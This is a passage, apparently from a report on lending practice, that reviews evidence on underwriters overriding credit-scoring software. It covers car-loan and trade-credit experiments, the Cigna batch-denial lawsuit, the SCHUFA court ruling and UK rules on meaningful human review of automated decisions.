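The clearest evidence on full discretion comes from American car loans. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) studied a large lender that buys loans from car dealers. From 2013 the lender randomly assigned each application either to its underwriters or to software that decided without them. It assigned about 2 million applications from some 4,000 dealerships this way, and about 140,000 became loans.

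The underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4 percent on the money invested. The software's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more (a 10.2 percent increase). They were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default (a 6.8 percent decrease), even though their interest rates were 0.44 points higher. The software was a simple regression equation, according to the online appendix by Jansen and colleagues. Regression is a standard statistical method that, in this case, estimates how much each fact about a borrower adds to the risk of default. The underwriters had guidelines that sorted the same kinds of facts into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate.

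The gap was widest for borrowers with low credit scores and high debts relative to their income, where the software's loans earned 5.3 points more. The published abstract of *Rise of the Machines* describes people and software as similar on simple, low-risk loans, but the appendix shows the software 2.6 points ahead among borrowers with high scores and low debts.

The underwriters also did badly on loans just under one of the lender's limits. A high-risk borrower who wanted to borrow more than 125 percent of the car's value needed an exception and had to pay a higher rate. Underwriters' loans clustered just below that limit, went to borrowers with lower scores and more past bankruptcies, and carried lower rates than the software set. Among loans near the limit, the software's lead in profit rose from 2.3 to 7.5 points, and its advantage in defaults within three years grew by 8 points.

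Pay may explain this. Dealers offer each loan to several lenders, so an underwriter who quotes a low rate is more likely to win it. Indarte (2021), in a critique that borrows the paper's title, *Rise of the Machines*, notes that these underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. Indarte asks whether complex loans went badly because underwriters could not process the information or because such loans were easier to manipulate. Researchers could test this by checking whether the clustering below 125 percent was stronger among complex loans, or whether underwriters beat the software at maximising their own pay. The answer matters for an override policy because a lender can reduce manipulation by changing how it pays underwriters, but a new bonus scheme will not help those who cannot process so much information.

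Indarte also wanted better evidence that the lottery was fair. Comparing all the applicants in the two groups would help test this, but the researchers had data only on the 7 percent or so of applications that became loans. The results in the published appendix are somewhat reassuring. The software's share of loans hardly varied with the racial make-up of the area around the dealership, and its lead in profit remained after adjustment for the day of the week and of the month. Because the data cover only funded loans, we cannot tell how many sound applicants either side turned away. Many of the loans were also still running, so the researchers had to estimate their final profit. Among the 19,000 or so that had reached the end of their original term, the software led by a similar 2.5 points.

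The results may not apply to other kinds of credit either. Indarte suspects that software would do worse where soft information matters more, as in small-business lending. She also points out that people try hard to keep a car they need for work, so a higher interest rate may cause fewer defaults on car loans than on other loans. Most importantly, the lender assigned each application to either the software or an underwriter, so no underwriter was correcting the software. The experiment is therefore a strong argument against letting this kind of underwriter work alone, but a weaker one against overrides.

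Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested a form of correction in trade credit, in which a supplier delivers goods and lets a business customer pay later. The suppliers used Credit2B, a platform that gives each customer a score and a recommended credit limit. Costello sits on the platform's advisory board. On November 30, 2018, the platform gave a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers a slider, set at the recommended limit, that they could move up or down "to incorporate your expertise and private information". The others saw the recommended number as before. Neither group knew about the experiment.

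Suppliers without the slider could still lend more or less than the platform recommended, within their own rules, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. After the slider appeared, departures from the recommendation grew 18 percent more among suppliers with it than among those without it. By February 2019, payment behaviour and credit scores had also improved more among the customers of suppliers with the slider, but the difference was detectable only for very obscure private firms with no public accounts or social media presence. When suppliers were competing for a customer, those with the slider took on worse risks but also won more orders, which may have been their aim.

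A slider suits credit limits, because an underwriter with mild doubts can cut a card limit by a fifth instead of having to accept or reject the applicant outright. But Costello and colleagues did not compare the slider with unlimited discretion, and they followed the suppliers for only three months. Suppliers also see a customer's orders and talk to its staff. A bank branch may know a long-standing customer almost as well, but an online lender knows very little about a new applicant beyond the data its software already uses.

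### Missing facts and crowded files

In the car loans, software gained most on complex applications, while in trade credit people helped most with obscure customers. Both results can be true, because an application can be hard to judge when the file contains many facts that interact or when it lacks the fact that matters.

Evidence from a lender in Zhejiang, China, supports this distinction. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines its loans to small-business owners. A model using more than 20,000 variables recommends whether to approve each application and on what amount, interest rate and term. The lender then assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. The sample covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024.

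The officers often overruled the model. It had recommended refusing 61 percent of the loans they approved. On average they lent about 162,000 yuan where the model suggested 127,000, and charged 14.5 percent interest where it suggested 18.2. Chen and colleagues estimate that the average loan earned 13,153 yuan and would have earned 12,109 if the company had followed the model. In their slides, the officers' changes added value on 57 percent of the loans.

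Officers did better when their notes contained soft information. Their contribution to profit was higher by 0.46 percent of the sum borrowed when they recorded that relatives would support the borrower, and by 0.44 percent when they had an explanation for a lawsuit or an odd cash flow. One officer traced a borrower's rising debts to a house renovation that was now finished. But when the borrower also had loans from other institutions, the officers' contribution was 1.5 points lower, the largest effect in the study. The model can already account for the many debts in such a file, so a conversation adds less.

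These figures depend heavily on how the researchers estimated what the company would have earned by following the model. They assumed that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the model's terms, and that the company would have lent money from refused applications to someone else at the previous month's average rate. They also assumed that a borrower offered a smaller limit would have borrowed proportionally less. This matters because the officers' advantage came mainly from lending more. When Chen and colleagues assumed instead that people would borrow the same sum up to the model's limit, all five measures of soft information had smaller effects, and only the explanations of lawsuits and cash flows remained significant at the 5 percent level. The harm from personal ties and sales pressure, described below, also shrank but remained clear. The study is therefore better evidence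 that bad incentives make overrides worse than that soft information improves them.

Consumer lenders should be cautious about applying either finding. A half-hour conversation costs too much for a small personal loan, though it may make sense for a mortgage or a self-employed applicant. The Chinese company lost very little principal because it pursues debtors through their relatives and business contacts, and because China has no personal bankruptcy. A wrongful approval costs a lender much more where borrowers can avoid repaying more easily, and the officers' generosity might not have been profitable there.

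### Showing reasons and writing them down

Underwriters can better choose when to disagree with the software if they can see why it made its recommendation. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) ran a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicants, and either saw the algorithm's rationale or did not. Joint decisions were better than those of people or the algorithm alone, though the size of the improvement varied across the four arrangements.

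In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explained that the algorithm was already accurate, so the gains came from a small number of cases in which an evaluator caught a mistake. Showing evaluators the algorithm's rationale did not make them disagree with it much more often, but it made their disagreements more selective and effective. The useful warning sign was a contradiction among the factors the algorithm highlighted. For example, an underwriter might notice that the software recommends refusal while listing mostly favourable facts. When people merely reached decisions differently from the algorithm, they disagreed more often but did not get better results. The joint decisions refused fewer sound borrowers without significantly increasing risky approvals.

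An experiment at a large Asian microloan company supports the same conclusion. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang found that evaluators made the best decisions when they had both a lot of information and the machine's explanations, and that this combination also reduced gender bias.

Some lenders do the opposite. Khoei (2025) reports in *When Models Fail* that when software at American car lenders refers an application, the credit analyst does not see all the factors behind the software's recommendation. This protects the analyst's independence but prevents them from noticing a contradiction or a missed payment that they are counting twice. Wang and colleagues' results support disclosure.

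The Chinese company required its officers to document every decision, so Chen and colleagues could not compare them with officers who had no such duty. Longer notes went with better results, but an officer who has learned more also has more to write, so lenders should not expect a minimum word count to produce better loans. An underwriter's reason is more useful if the lender can check it later. For example, "Award letter shows pension starting in March" gives a fact and the evidence for it, unlike "good impression".

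### What underwriters earn from an override

At the Chinese lender, incentives distorted overrides even though officers had to give reasons. An officer's contribution to profit was about one percentage point lower when the borrower came from the officer's home town, and 0.7 points lower when the officer was behind colleagues in the number of approvals. The company had encouraged that comparison by displaying everyone's progress in real time on a large screen in the meeting room.

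Until July 1, 2024, the company did not explicitly count loan quality when it evaluated officers. From that date it gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on the officer's loans from the previous 12 months. Chen and colleagues compared the two halves of the year and found that the penalty associated with home-town ties fell from 1.6 points to 0.3, while the value associated with information about family support rose from 0.2 points to 0.8.

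Other problems grew. The penalty for lagging behind colleagues rose from 0.6 to 0.9 points, and the one for borrowers with other loans rose from 1.3 to 1.7. Loans approved in the busiest hours of the day were no worse than others in the first half of the year but 0.6 points worse in the second. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers relied less on the model once their own pay depended on loan quality, and that the extra care tired them. Their evidence is only a before-and-after comparison, and at about the same time the company separated the loan department from the one that solicited applications, which could itself have reduced the pressure to approve.

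The American car lender already paid its underwriters partly for quality, and they still clustered risky loans just under the 125 percent line, so rewarding quality is sensible but not enough. A lender can also bar staff from deciding on people they know, keep anyone who earns a commission on a sale from approving it, and stop displaying approval counts as a competition.

### When the economy changes suddenly

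Software trained on past loans may fail when conditions change, which is a strong argument for keeping underwriters with real authority. Khoei examined this argument using American car loans made between January 2018 and December 2022, before and after the start of the Covid pandemic.

At two of the lenders, Nissan Finance and Volkswagen Financial Services, the share of loans decided by software jumped at certain credit scores, such as 720 at Nissan. Khoei used regression discontinuity, the threshold comparison described earlier, on about 180,000 loans near these scores. Before the pandemic, loans decided by software defaulted at a similar rate to those decided by people. This fits the earlier experiment, since the jumps occur at fairly high scores, where Jansen and colleagues found a smaller gap. Khoei estimates that after the pandemic began, automation raised the default rate by 3.6 percentage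 points within 12 months, 9.1 within 24 and 14.3 within 36.

The 14-point estimate is surprisingly large, given that only 2.7 percent of all the loans in the comparison defaulted within 36 months. The method produces such a large number because crossing one of these scores moved only about 8 or 9 borrowers in every 100 from an underwriter to the software, and Khoei attributes the entire difference in defaults to them. A difference of roughly one percentage point between the two sides of a score therefore becomes an estimate of 14 points for the borrowers whose treatment changed. The method magnifies any small disturbance in the same way, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

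Khoei also compared fully automated lenders with lenders that used both software and people. After the pandemic began, default rates within 36 months rose by 2.6 percentage points more at the fully automated lenders. The increase was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the car's value. This comparison covers more of the market, but the two groups of lenders may have differed in other ways that affected defaults during the pandemic.

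Loans that people underwrote became smaller and shorter relative to those the software underwrote. Khoei argues that underwriters recognized that payment holidays and government support had inflated credit scores, and that they anticipated layoffs in badly hit industries. This is plausible, although the data record the terms of the loans, not the underwriters' reasons. The gap later narrowed, probably because lenders had updated their models. Lenders that used both methods moved only 2.6 percent of their loans from software to people, and Khoei suggests that they lacked trained staff. A lender that wants underwriters to help in a crisis has to employ them beforehand.

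The direction of overrides differed between studies. During the pandemic, the apparent benefit came from tightening, which would have been ruled out by a policy that let underwriters overrule only refusals. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, it came from approving people whom the algorithm would have refused. Costello and colleagues' suppliers used the slider both ways, though their increases were larger on average than their cuts. The Chinese officers rarely turned down an applicant whom the model had approved, so their results provide almost no evidence about that kind of override.

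On balance, this favours letting underwriters overrule the software in both directions. But when a shock affects a whole industry, managers should act on what underwriters notice by changing the cut-offs or loan terms for everyone. Otherwise, two people laid off by the same airline could get different answers because one underwriter reads the news more closely than another.

### Second signatures and limits on overrides

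Field evidence on second signatures is thin. Costello and colleagues mention that some suppliers' staff had to follow the recommendation strictly, while others could depart from it a little without senior approval, but they did not compare the two rules. At the car lender, loans above 125 percent of the car's value needed an exception, and loans clustered just below that limit. The higher rate above the limit may have caused this as much as the need for an exception did. Still, a bank that requires a second signature on loans above 10,000 should check how many overrides are for loans just below that amount.

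If a second person must sign a random share of overrides as well as the largest ones, underwriters cannot be sure of avoiding review by keeping an override just below the size threshold. The second person should read the file before learning what the first decided, or the signature may only add delay.

Lu reports that excessive disagreement with the software made decisions worse, and Wang and colleagues describe the effect of disagreement as nonlinear. Neither gives a maximum override rate that another lender could adopt, and the right rate depends on how often the software is wrong and how much the underwriters know. The 61 percent at the Chinese lender is the share of approved loans that the model had refused, so it is no guide to the right rate. Nobody can work out what share of all refusals the officers reversed, because the company may not keep data on rejected applicants.

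A fixed monthly limit would also be a problem in a recession. The software's estimates may be wrong for many more applicants, so underwriters should override it more often, but they would reach the limit partway through the month. It would be better to use the override rate as a warning sign. If it doubles, a manager should find out whether the model has deteriorated or whether the applicants or the bonus scheme have changed. A manager should also investigate a rate near zero, since underwriters may be accepting the software's decisions without checking them.

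### Keeping an override log

A lender can learn which of its overrides were worthwhile by recording them and waiting. Take again the invented lender that earns 800 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 5,000 on one that defaults. Its log might contain these entries:

| Software's recommendation and estimated risk | Underwriter's decision | Recorded reason | Outcome | Gain or loss from the override |
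|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, 15% | Approve | Letter confirms pension from March | Repaid | +800 |
| Refuse, 16% | Approve | Good impression | Defaulted | −5,000 |
| Approve, 11% | Approve half the amount | Income falls in winter | Repaid | −400, if the full loan would also have been repaid |
| Approve, 7% | Refuse | Employer is closing the site | No loan | Unknown |

The underwriter must make each log entry before the outcome is known, and should record the reason when making the decision. The log must also include the cases in which the underwriter agreed with the software, because the lender paid for those reviews too.

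Suppose that in one year the underwriters read 600 applications that the software recommended refusing, with an average estimated risk of 15 percent. They uphold 400 refusals and approve 200 loans. Three years later, 182 of those borrowers have repaid and 18 have defaulted. The overrides earned

$$182 \times 800 - 18 \times 5{,}000 = 55{,}600.$$

If the lender had followed the software, it would have refused all 200 and earned nothing. Reading the 600 files at 40 each cost 24,000, so the reviews made 31,600 after costs. This calculation doesn't depend on the software's estimates being right, but it assumes that the money would otherwise have sat idle. A lender that is short of funds should also subtract what it could have earned by lending the money elsewhere, much as Chen and colleagues did.

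Sorting the same loans by the recorded reason tells the lender more:

| Reason for approving | Loans | Defaults | Profit before review costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented fact missing from the data | 120 | 6 | 61,200 |
| Good impression of the applicant | 80 | 12 | −5,600 |

All the profit came from overrides based on documented facts. The applicants approved because they made a good impression defaulted at a rate of 15 percent, exactly what the software had estimated, so the impressions seem to have added nothing. The lender lost money on this group, but one default fewer would have turned the loss into a profit of 200, so it should collect more cases before drawing a firm conclusion.

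Results for individual underwriters are even less certain. If an underwriter makes 20 overrides and the true default risk on each is 13.8 percent, this lender's break-even level, there is about a 22 percent chance that at most one borrower will default, so a manager who rewards that record may be rewarding luck.

The lender must also track every loan for the same length of time before comparing default rates. Among the car loans near the 125 percent line, 3.5 percent defaulted within 12 months and 21.3 percent within 36 months. The difference between underwriters and software became clear only after two years.

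The lender cannot use the log to work out the value of the last entry in the first table, where the underwriter refused someone whom the software would have approved. Suppose there are 100 such refusals, with an average estimated risk of 10 percent. If the estimate was right, 10 applicants would have defaulted and 90 would have repaid, so the refusals cost the lender 22,000. If the underwriters had noticed real dangers and 30 would have defaulted, the refusals saved 94,000. The log is the same in both cases because nobody received a loan. The lender also cannot infer the missing outcomes from approved applicants with similar data, since the underwriter may have refused these people because of something that was not in the data.

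The comparison on either side of the lower cut-off, described earlier, gives some evidence about refusals near that point. To test other refusals, the lender could approve a small, random share of the applicants its underwriters want to turn down and see who repays. If 30 percent of them default, the lender will lose an average of 940 per loan, and the borrowers who default will suffer too. The lender should therefore exclude anyone who clearly cannot afford the loan, so the underwriters' most confident refusals will remain untested.

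## Making sure that human review is more than a formality

Some underwriters have full authority to overrule the software but hardly ever use it. Review is nominal when the person signing off does not in practice examine the case or change outcomes. Nominal review wastes the underwriter's time and can put the lender in breach of data protection law, because the European Union and the United Kingdom both have special rules for decisions that software makes alone.

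### Why reviewers stop looking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of looking for evidence and weighing it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) drew together research on it in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* and found mixed results. People often miss a system's errors because they rely on it too much, but they also overrule correct outputs because they trust it too little. Training reviewers, or showing them how confident the system is, has helped in some studies and not in others. The Chinese loan officers described earlier were not deferring to their model. A lender therefore has to find out how its own underwriters behave.

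Sterz and colleagues argue that people can oversee a system effectively only if they can change the outcome, know enough about the case, can keep their attention on it and want to do the job properly. The argument is philosophical and the paper does not test it, but it is useful for diagnosing why human review fails. More training, for example, will not help an underwriter who has no time to review the case.

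An underwriter who must clear 120 files in a seven-hour day has 3.5 minutes to open each file, read it, decide and write down a reason. That may be enough if the underwriter only has to check that the name on a payslip matches the application, but it is too little for a self-employed applicant with two years of accounts. If the underwriter spends 15 minutes on each of the 20 hardest files, the other 100 get 72 seconds each. The quickest way to clear those is to agree with the software, since an override usually needs a written reason and agreement often does not.

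Underwriters may also have formal authority that they cannot safely use. For example, naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, uses software to predict how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the predicted days, and staff who missed it risked discipline, so disagreeing with the software put their jobs at risk.

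### When software also prepares the file

Even an underwriter with time and authority can judge only the information on the screen. AI language models now summarise applicants' documents for some lenders, including the regional American bank mentioned earlier that uses AI on complicated tax returns. In corporate lending, according to Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026), such tools also flag unusual trends and help to draft the memo that recommends a loan. The article describes how a tool's role can grow without anyone deciding that it should. A bank buys a tool to copy figures out of financial statements, the tool begins to flag risks and then to draft parts of the memo, and eventually the bank's risk ratings change with the tool's output.

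Language models sometimes mislead underwriters by inventing statements in a summary, known as hallucination, or by leaving out important facts. An underwriter can catch invented statements if each statement links to the page it came from, but omissions are harder to catch. Suppose a model had summarised the application of the German man with the severance payment as "no employer, no current income, retirement planned". All of that would be true, but because it leaves out the severance payment, an underwriter who read only the summary would probably refuse him.

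The same software may supply both the score and the summary that the underwriter reads. If it misreads a monthly income of 3,000 as 300, the score will be poor and the summary will list low income as the reason. The underwriter will see two pieces of evidence that agree, although both come from the same mistake.

Lenders can measure how much their summaries leave out. An experienced underwriter reads the original documents in 100 files and lists every fact that could affect the decision, and a colleague then looks for those facts in the summaries. If the summaries lack an important fact in eight files, an underwriter who relies on them will decide those eight without it, however carefully they read the summaries. The lender can use the results to decide which documents an underwriter must always open.

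### Cigna's batches of refusals

The best-known dispute over nominal review concerns health insurance claims, where software and people divide the work much as they do in underwriting. In March 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum described a system called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. Cigna kept a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses, and software flagged claims that did not match. The company's doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, but former employees said that Cigna's doctors saw no patient records. "We literally click and submit," one of them said, adding that 50 refusals took ten seconds.

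Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in those two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at that speed. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards of the PxDx cases they had handled.

As with the small loans discussed earlier, a proper review of a small claim can cost more than it is worth. Former executives told ProPublica that refusing a claim in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many small claims. Batch sign-off made refusing them cheap. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would lead it to refuse over 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. It also expected only 5 percent of people to appeal against a PxDx refusal, so most mistakes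 would go unchallenged.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, did appeal after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although it is hard to see how he could have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. The case suggests that a slower review can also go wrong if the reviewer applies the same rule without asking whether it makes sense.

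Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. The reporters could not establish how many claims the system approved, so the share it turned down cannot be calculated from the number of refusals.

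Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), issued in March 2025 by the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, allowed part of the case to continue. The patients' health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. The judge wrote that Cigna could not reasonably read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm. However, American judges generally assume at that stage of a case that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the order did not establish what the doctors had done. The judge also dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits and found no real dispute that three of the six plaintiffs had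 received their refusals through some other process.

In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), its lawyers said that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal, and that the 1.2-second figure was inaccurate. They also argued that the doctors could work efficiently because Cigna had already based its coverage policies on medical research. Checking whether a code is on a list does take little time, but doctors are needed only for cases that require medical judgement, and comparing codes is not enough to decide those.

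The case was still at an early stage in late 2026. One of the three plaintiffs with live claims against PxDx dropped out in August (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and a similar lawsuit was under way in Connecticut. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on October 30 a group of patients asked a California federal court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people, apparently in this case. Under the timetable both sides proposed, Cigna has until January 11, 2027 to oppose the request. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027.

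### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

The California case depends largely on what Cigna's health plans promised. In the European Union, credit applicants have a more general protection under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Many companies believed they could avoid these restrictions by having an employee take the final step. The EU's Court of Justice made that much less certain in a judgment on December 7, 2023. *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* (Noguera, 2024) introduces and reprints the judgment.

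A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit bureau SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general account of its methods, but it refused to reveal which factors it had used and how it weighted them, saying these were trade secrets. It added that its business customers, not SCHUFA, decided whether to sign contracts with people. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and she then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

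For Article 22 to apply, there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person significantly. The Court of Justice took these conditions in turn:

1. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble mentions measures that significantly affect someone and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The judges concluded that the term was broad enough to include the result of a credit score calculation.
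2. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, and nobody disputed that this was profiling, meaning the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's finances or reliability.
3. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks drew "strongly" on the score and that one which was too low led to a refusal in almost all cases. The score therefore affected OQ significantly, even though another company formally refused the loan.

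The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions to explain the logic of the score. The bank generally would not know that logic, so it could not explain it either. People could lose the protection of Article 22 only because two companies had divided the work between them.

The Court of Justice held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender draws strongly. Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has given explicit consent. Even then, the person must have safeguards. The Wiesbaden court doubted whether German law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring, and the Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

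Noguera writes that a bank employee took the final decision on OQ's loan. The Court of Justice asked how much the earlier credit score had determined the result. It did not examine how the employee had worked or say what a proper review would involve, so a lender can't learn from the judgment how many minutes an underwriter needs or how often an underwriter must disagree with the score.

It is also unclear when a lender draws "strongly" on a score. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants whose scores are below a certain level almost certainly does, but it is much less clear whether one that refuses 60 does. Nathan Genicot points out in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) that the same score may therefore be a decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does. The bureau has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, and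 at that point it may not know how its customers will use the score.

Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, question the factual basis of the SCHUFA judgment. In their experience, credit bureaus' contracts usually tell lenders to consider other factors as well. Such a term would help a bureau if lenders followed it, but the Court of Justice relied on a finding about what banks do in practice. They also suggest that the Court's reasoning may not extend to cases without the gap in protection that worried the judges, such as when a bank calculates its own score and can explain it. If an employee at that bank approves every recommendation with a click, a court would have to decide whether the bank's own decision was solely automated, and the SCHUFA judgment is of limited help there.

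### The British test

The SCHUFA judgment does not bind British courts, as the law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, and the United Kingdom has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act does not define the phrase further, but it lets the government specify by regulation which situations count. The new rules took effect on February 5, 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

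British lenders may now make most solely automated decisions as long as they provide safeguards, including human intervention on request and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits, which matter to life insurers, still apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data such as health information. A lender can therefore either give every applicant a real review or admit that software decides. A lender that reviews applications only nominally pays for underwriters and still owes applicants the safeguards, because its decisions still count as solely automated.

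The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the United Kingdom, published draft guidance on the new test in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should meet five criteria:

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
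- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects meaningful human review of every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because applicants whose files nobody checked have had no human involvement in their decisions. The review must come before the lender applies the decision, and the lender should keep a record of what the reviewer did. Designing the model or typing in the applicant's data does not count as review. The ICO's draft guidance lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a significant decision and treats insurance decisions as likely to be significant too.

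Systems that apply rules people set in advance are harder to classify. In the ICO's view, a system that only applies a simple human rule, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, is not making its own decision. A lender might say the same of software that rejects applicants under 18. But a score that weighs someone's income and missed payments evaluates that person and falls within the rules on automated decisions. The German banks' traffic light relies partly on such a score and would probably fall within those rules too.

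The ICO has already seen human review fail the test in recruitment. It reports in *Meaningful human involvement* that most of the employers it dealt with believed their managers made the hiring decisions, but the evidence indicated that software often did. Its case study resembles the German traffic light. A manager can see every candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager has been trained to review all the candidates, but reads the green ones carefully and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated. A bank's staff could likewise review applicants with yellow lights properly and those with red lights only nominally.

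This guidance may still change. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes it as a draft under consultation that will feed into a statutory code of practice. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also acknowledges that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently. But the main idea is older than the Act. In 2019 the ICO already told organisations that reviewers must weigh up and interpret a recommendation rather than routinely apply it. It also wanted them to monitor reviewers who routinely agreed with the software and could not show that they had assessed its output, and to make sure nobody suffered for disagreeing, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

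### Testing the reviewers

A high agreement rate proves nothing by itself. Suppose an underwriter reviews 10,000 recommendations and agrees with 97 percent of them. Call a recommendation wrong if an underwriter who had read the whole file should reject it. The same agreement rate could then arise in very different ways:

| Situation | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones rejected | Sound ones rejected | Agreement |
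|---|---|---|---|---|
| The underwriter finds every error | 300 | 300 | 0 | 97% |
| The underwriter finds a fifth of the errors | 500 | 100 | 200 | 97% |
| The underwriter rejects 3 percent at random | 500 | 15 | 285 | 97% |

A lender can tell these apart by asking underwriters to record a judgement before they see the software's score. Suppose an underwriter does this for 200 files and disagrees with the software on 40. After seeing the software's recommendations, the underwriter adopts them in 34 of those cases, so the final agreement rate is again 97 percent. Some switches may be sensible, for instance if the software picked up a missed payment that the underwriter had overlooked. If the underwriter can't name a new fact that justified the switch in most of the 34 cases, automation bias is the more likely explanation.

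The underwriter has to base the first judgement on the original documents, since a summary written by the same software may reveal its recommendation. This takes longer, so a lender might require it for a random one in twenty files, or six of the 120 in the busy underwriter's day. After making the first judgement, the underwriter should see both the score and the reasons for it before making the final decision, because the field experiments described earlier found that reasons help people choose when to disagree.

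Time logs are a cheaper way to check reviews. They record how long a file was open and which documents the underwriter looked at. If someone approves a mortgage in 20 seconds without opening the payslips, the review was almost certainly a formality. A long time is much weaker evidence of a real review, because underwriters may leave a file open while they do something else, or on purpose if they know about the log. Managers should look at the whole range of times, since an average of 3.5 minutes can include 100 files that took barely a minute each. They should also record exactly what the log measures, or they may end up in a dispute like the one over Cigna's 1.2 seconds.

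The most direct test uses seeded files, which contain planted errors. The lender copies old applications, changes the names and introduces a mistake that makes the software's recommendation wrong. It might add a zero to an income, attach another person's foreclosure to the credit report or leave a pension letter out of the summary. It then mixes these files into the underwriter's normal work. Suppose the underwriter catches 10 of 50 planted errors, or 20 percent. If the 10,000 real files contain 500 errors of similar difficulty, the underwriter will catch about 100 and miss about 400. With only 50 test files the estimate is rough, and the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 335, or two thirds of the errors, to about 445.

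The result depends on whether the planted errors resemble real ones. An income with an extra zero is easier to spot than a missing letter, so a test of obvious mistakes will make the underwriter look too good. The lender can base the test on errors that customers or auditors have found, although it will then lack the kinds that nobody has noticed. The test should also include altered files without errors, because an underwriter who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Three planted errors a week would spread the 50 over about four months, so the underwriter would have little reason to expect one in any particular file. The lender must remove the test files before it sends out letters or reports anything to a credit bureau.

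Neither the British Act nor the ICO's draft sets a minimum score on such a test. An underwriter who reads every file and has real authority may therefore meet the legal criteria while catching only a fifth of the errors, and the lender could defend its record of human involvement even though the review works poorly.

A lender that gets such a result can test the remedy in the same way. It could give half its underwriters, chosen at random, 60 files a day instead of 120. If their catch rate rises from 20 to 60 percent, they would miss about 200 of the 500 errors instead of 400, and the lender would know that workload was a large part of the problem. If the rate hardly changes, the lender should look at the summaries, the bonus scheme and what happens to underwriters who disagree. If a careful review takes 15 minutes, an underwriter can do only 28 a day. A lender that can't afford enough underwriters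 to review all 120 files that carefully should choose the 28 where review helps most and treat the other 92 as automated decisions, with the safeguards the law requires for those.

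## Testing the combined decision for discrimination

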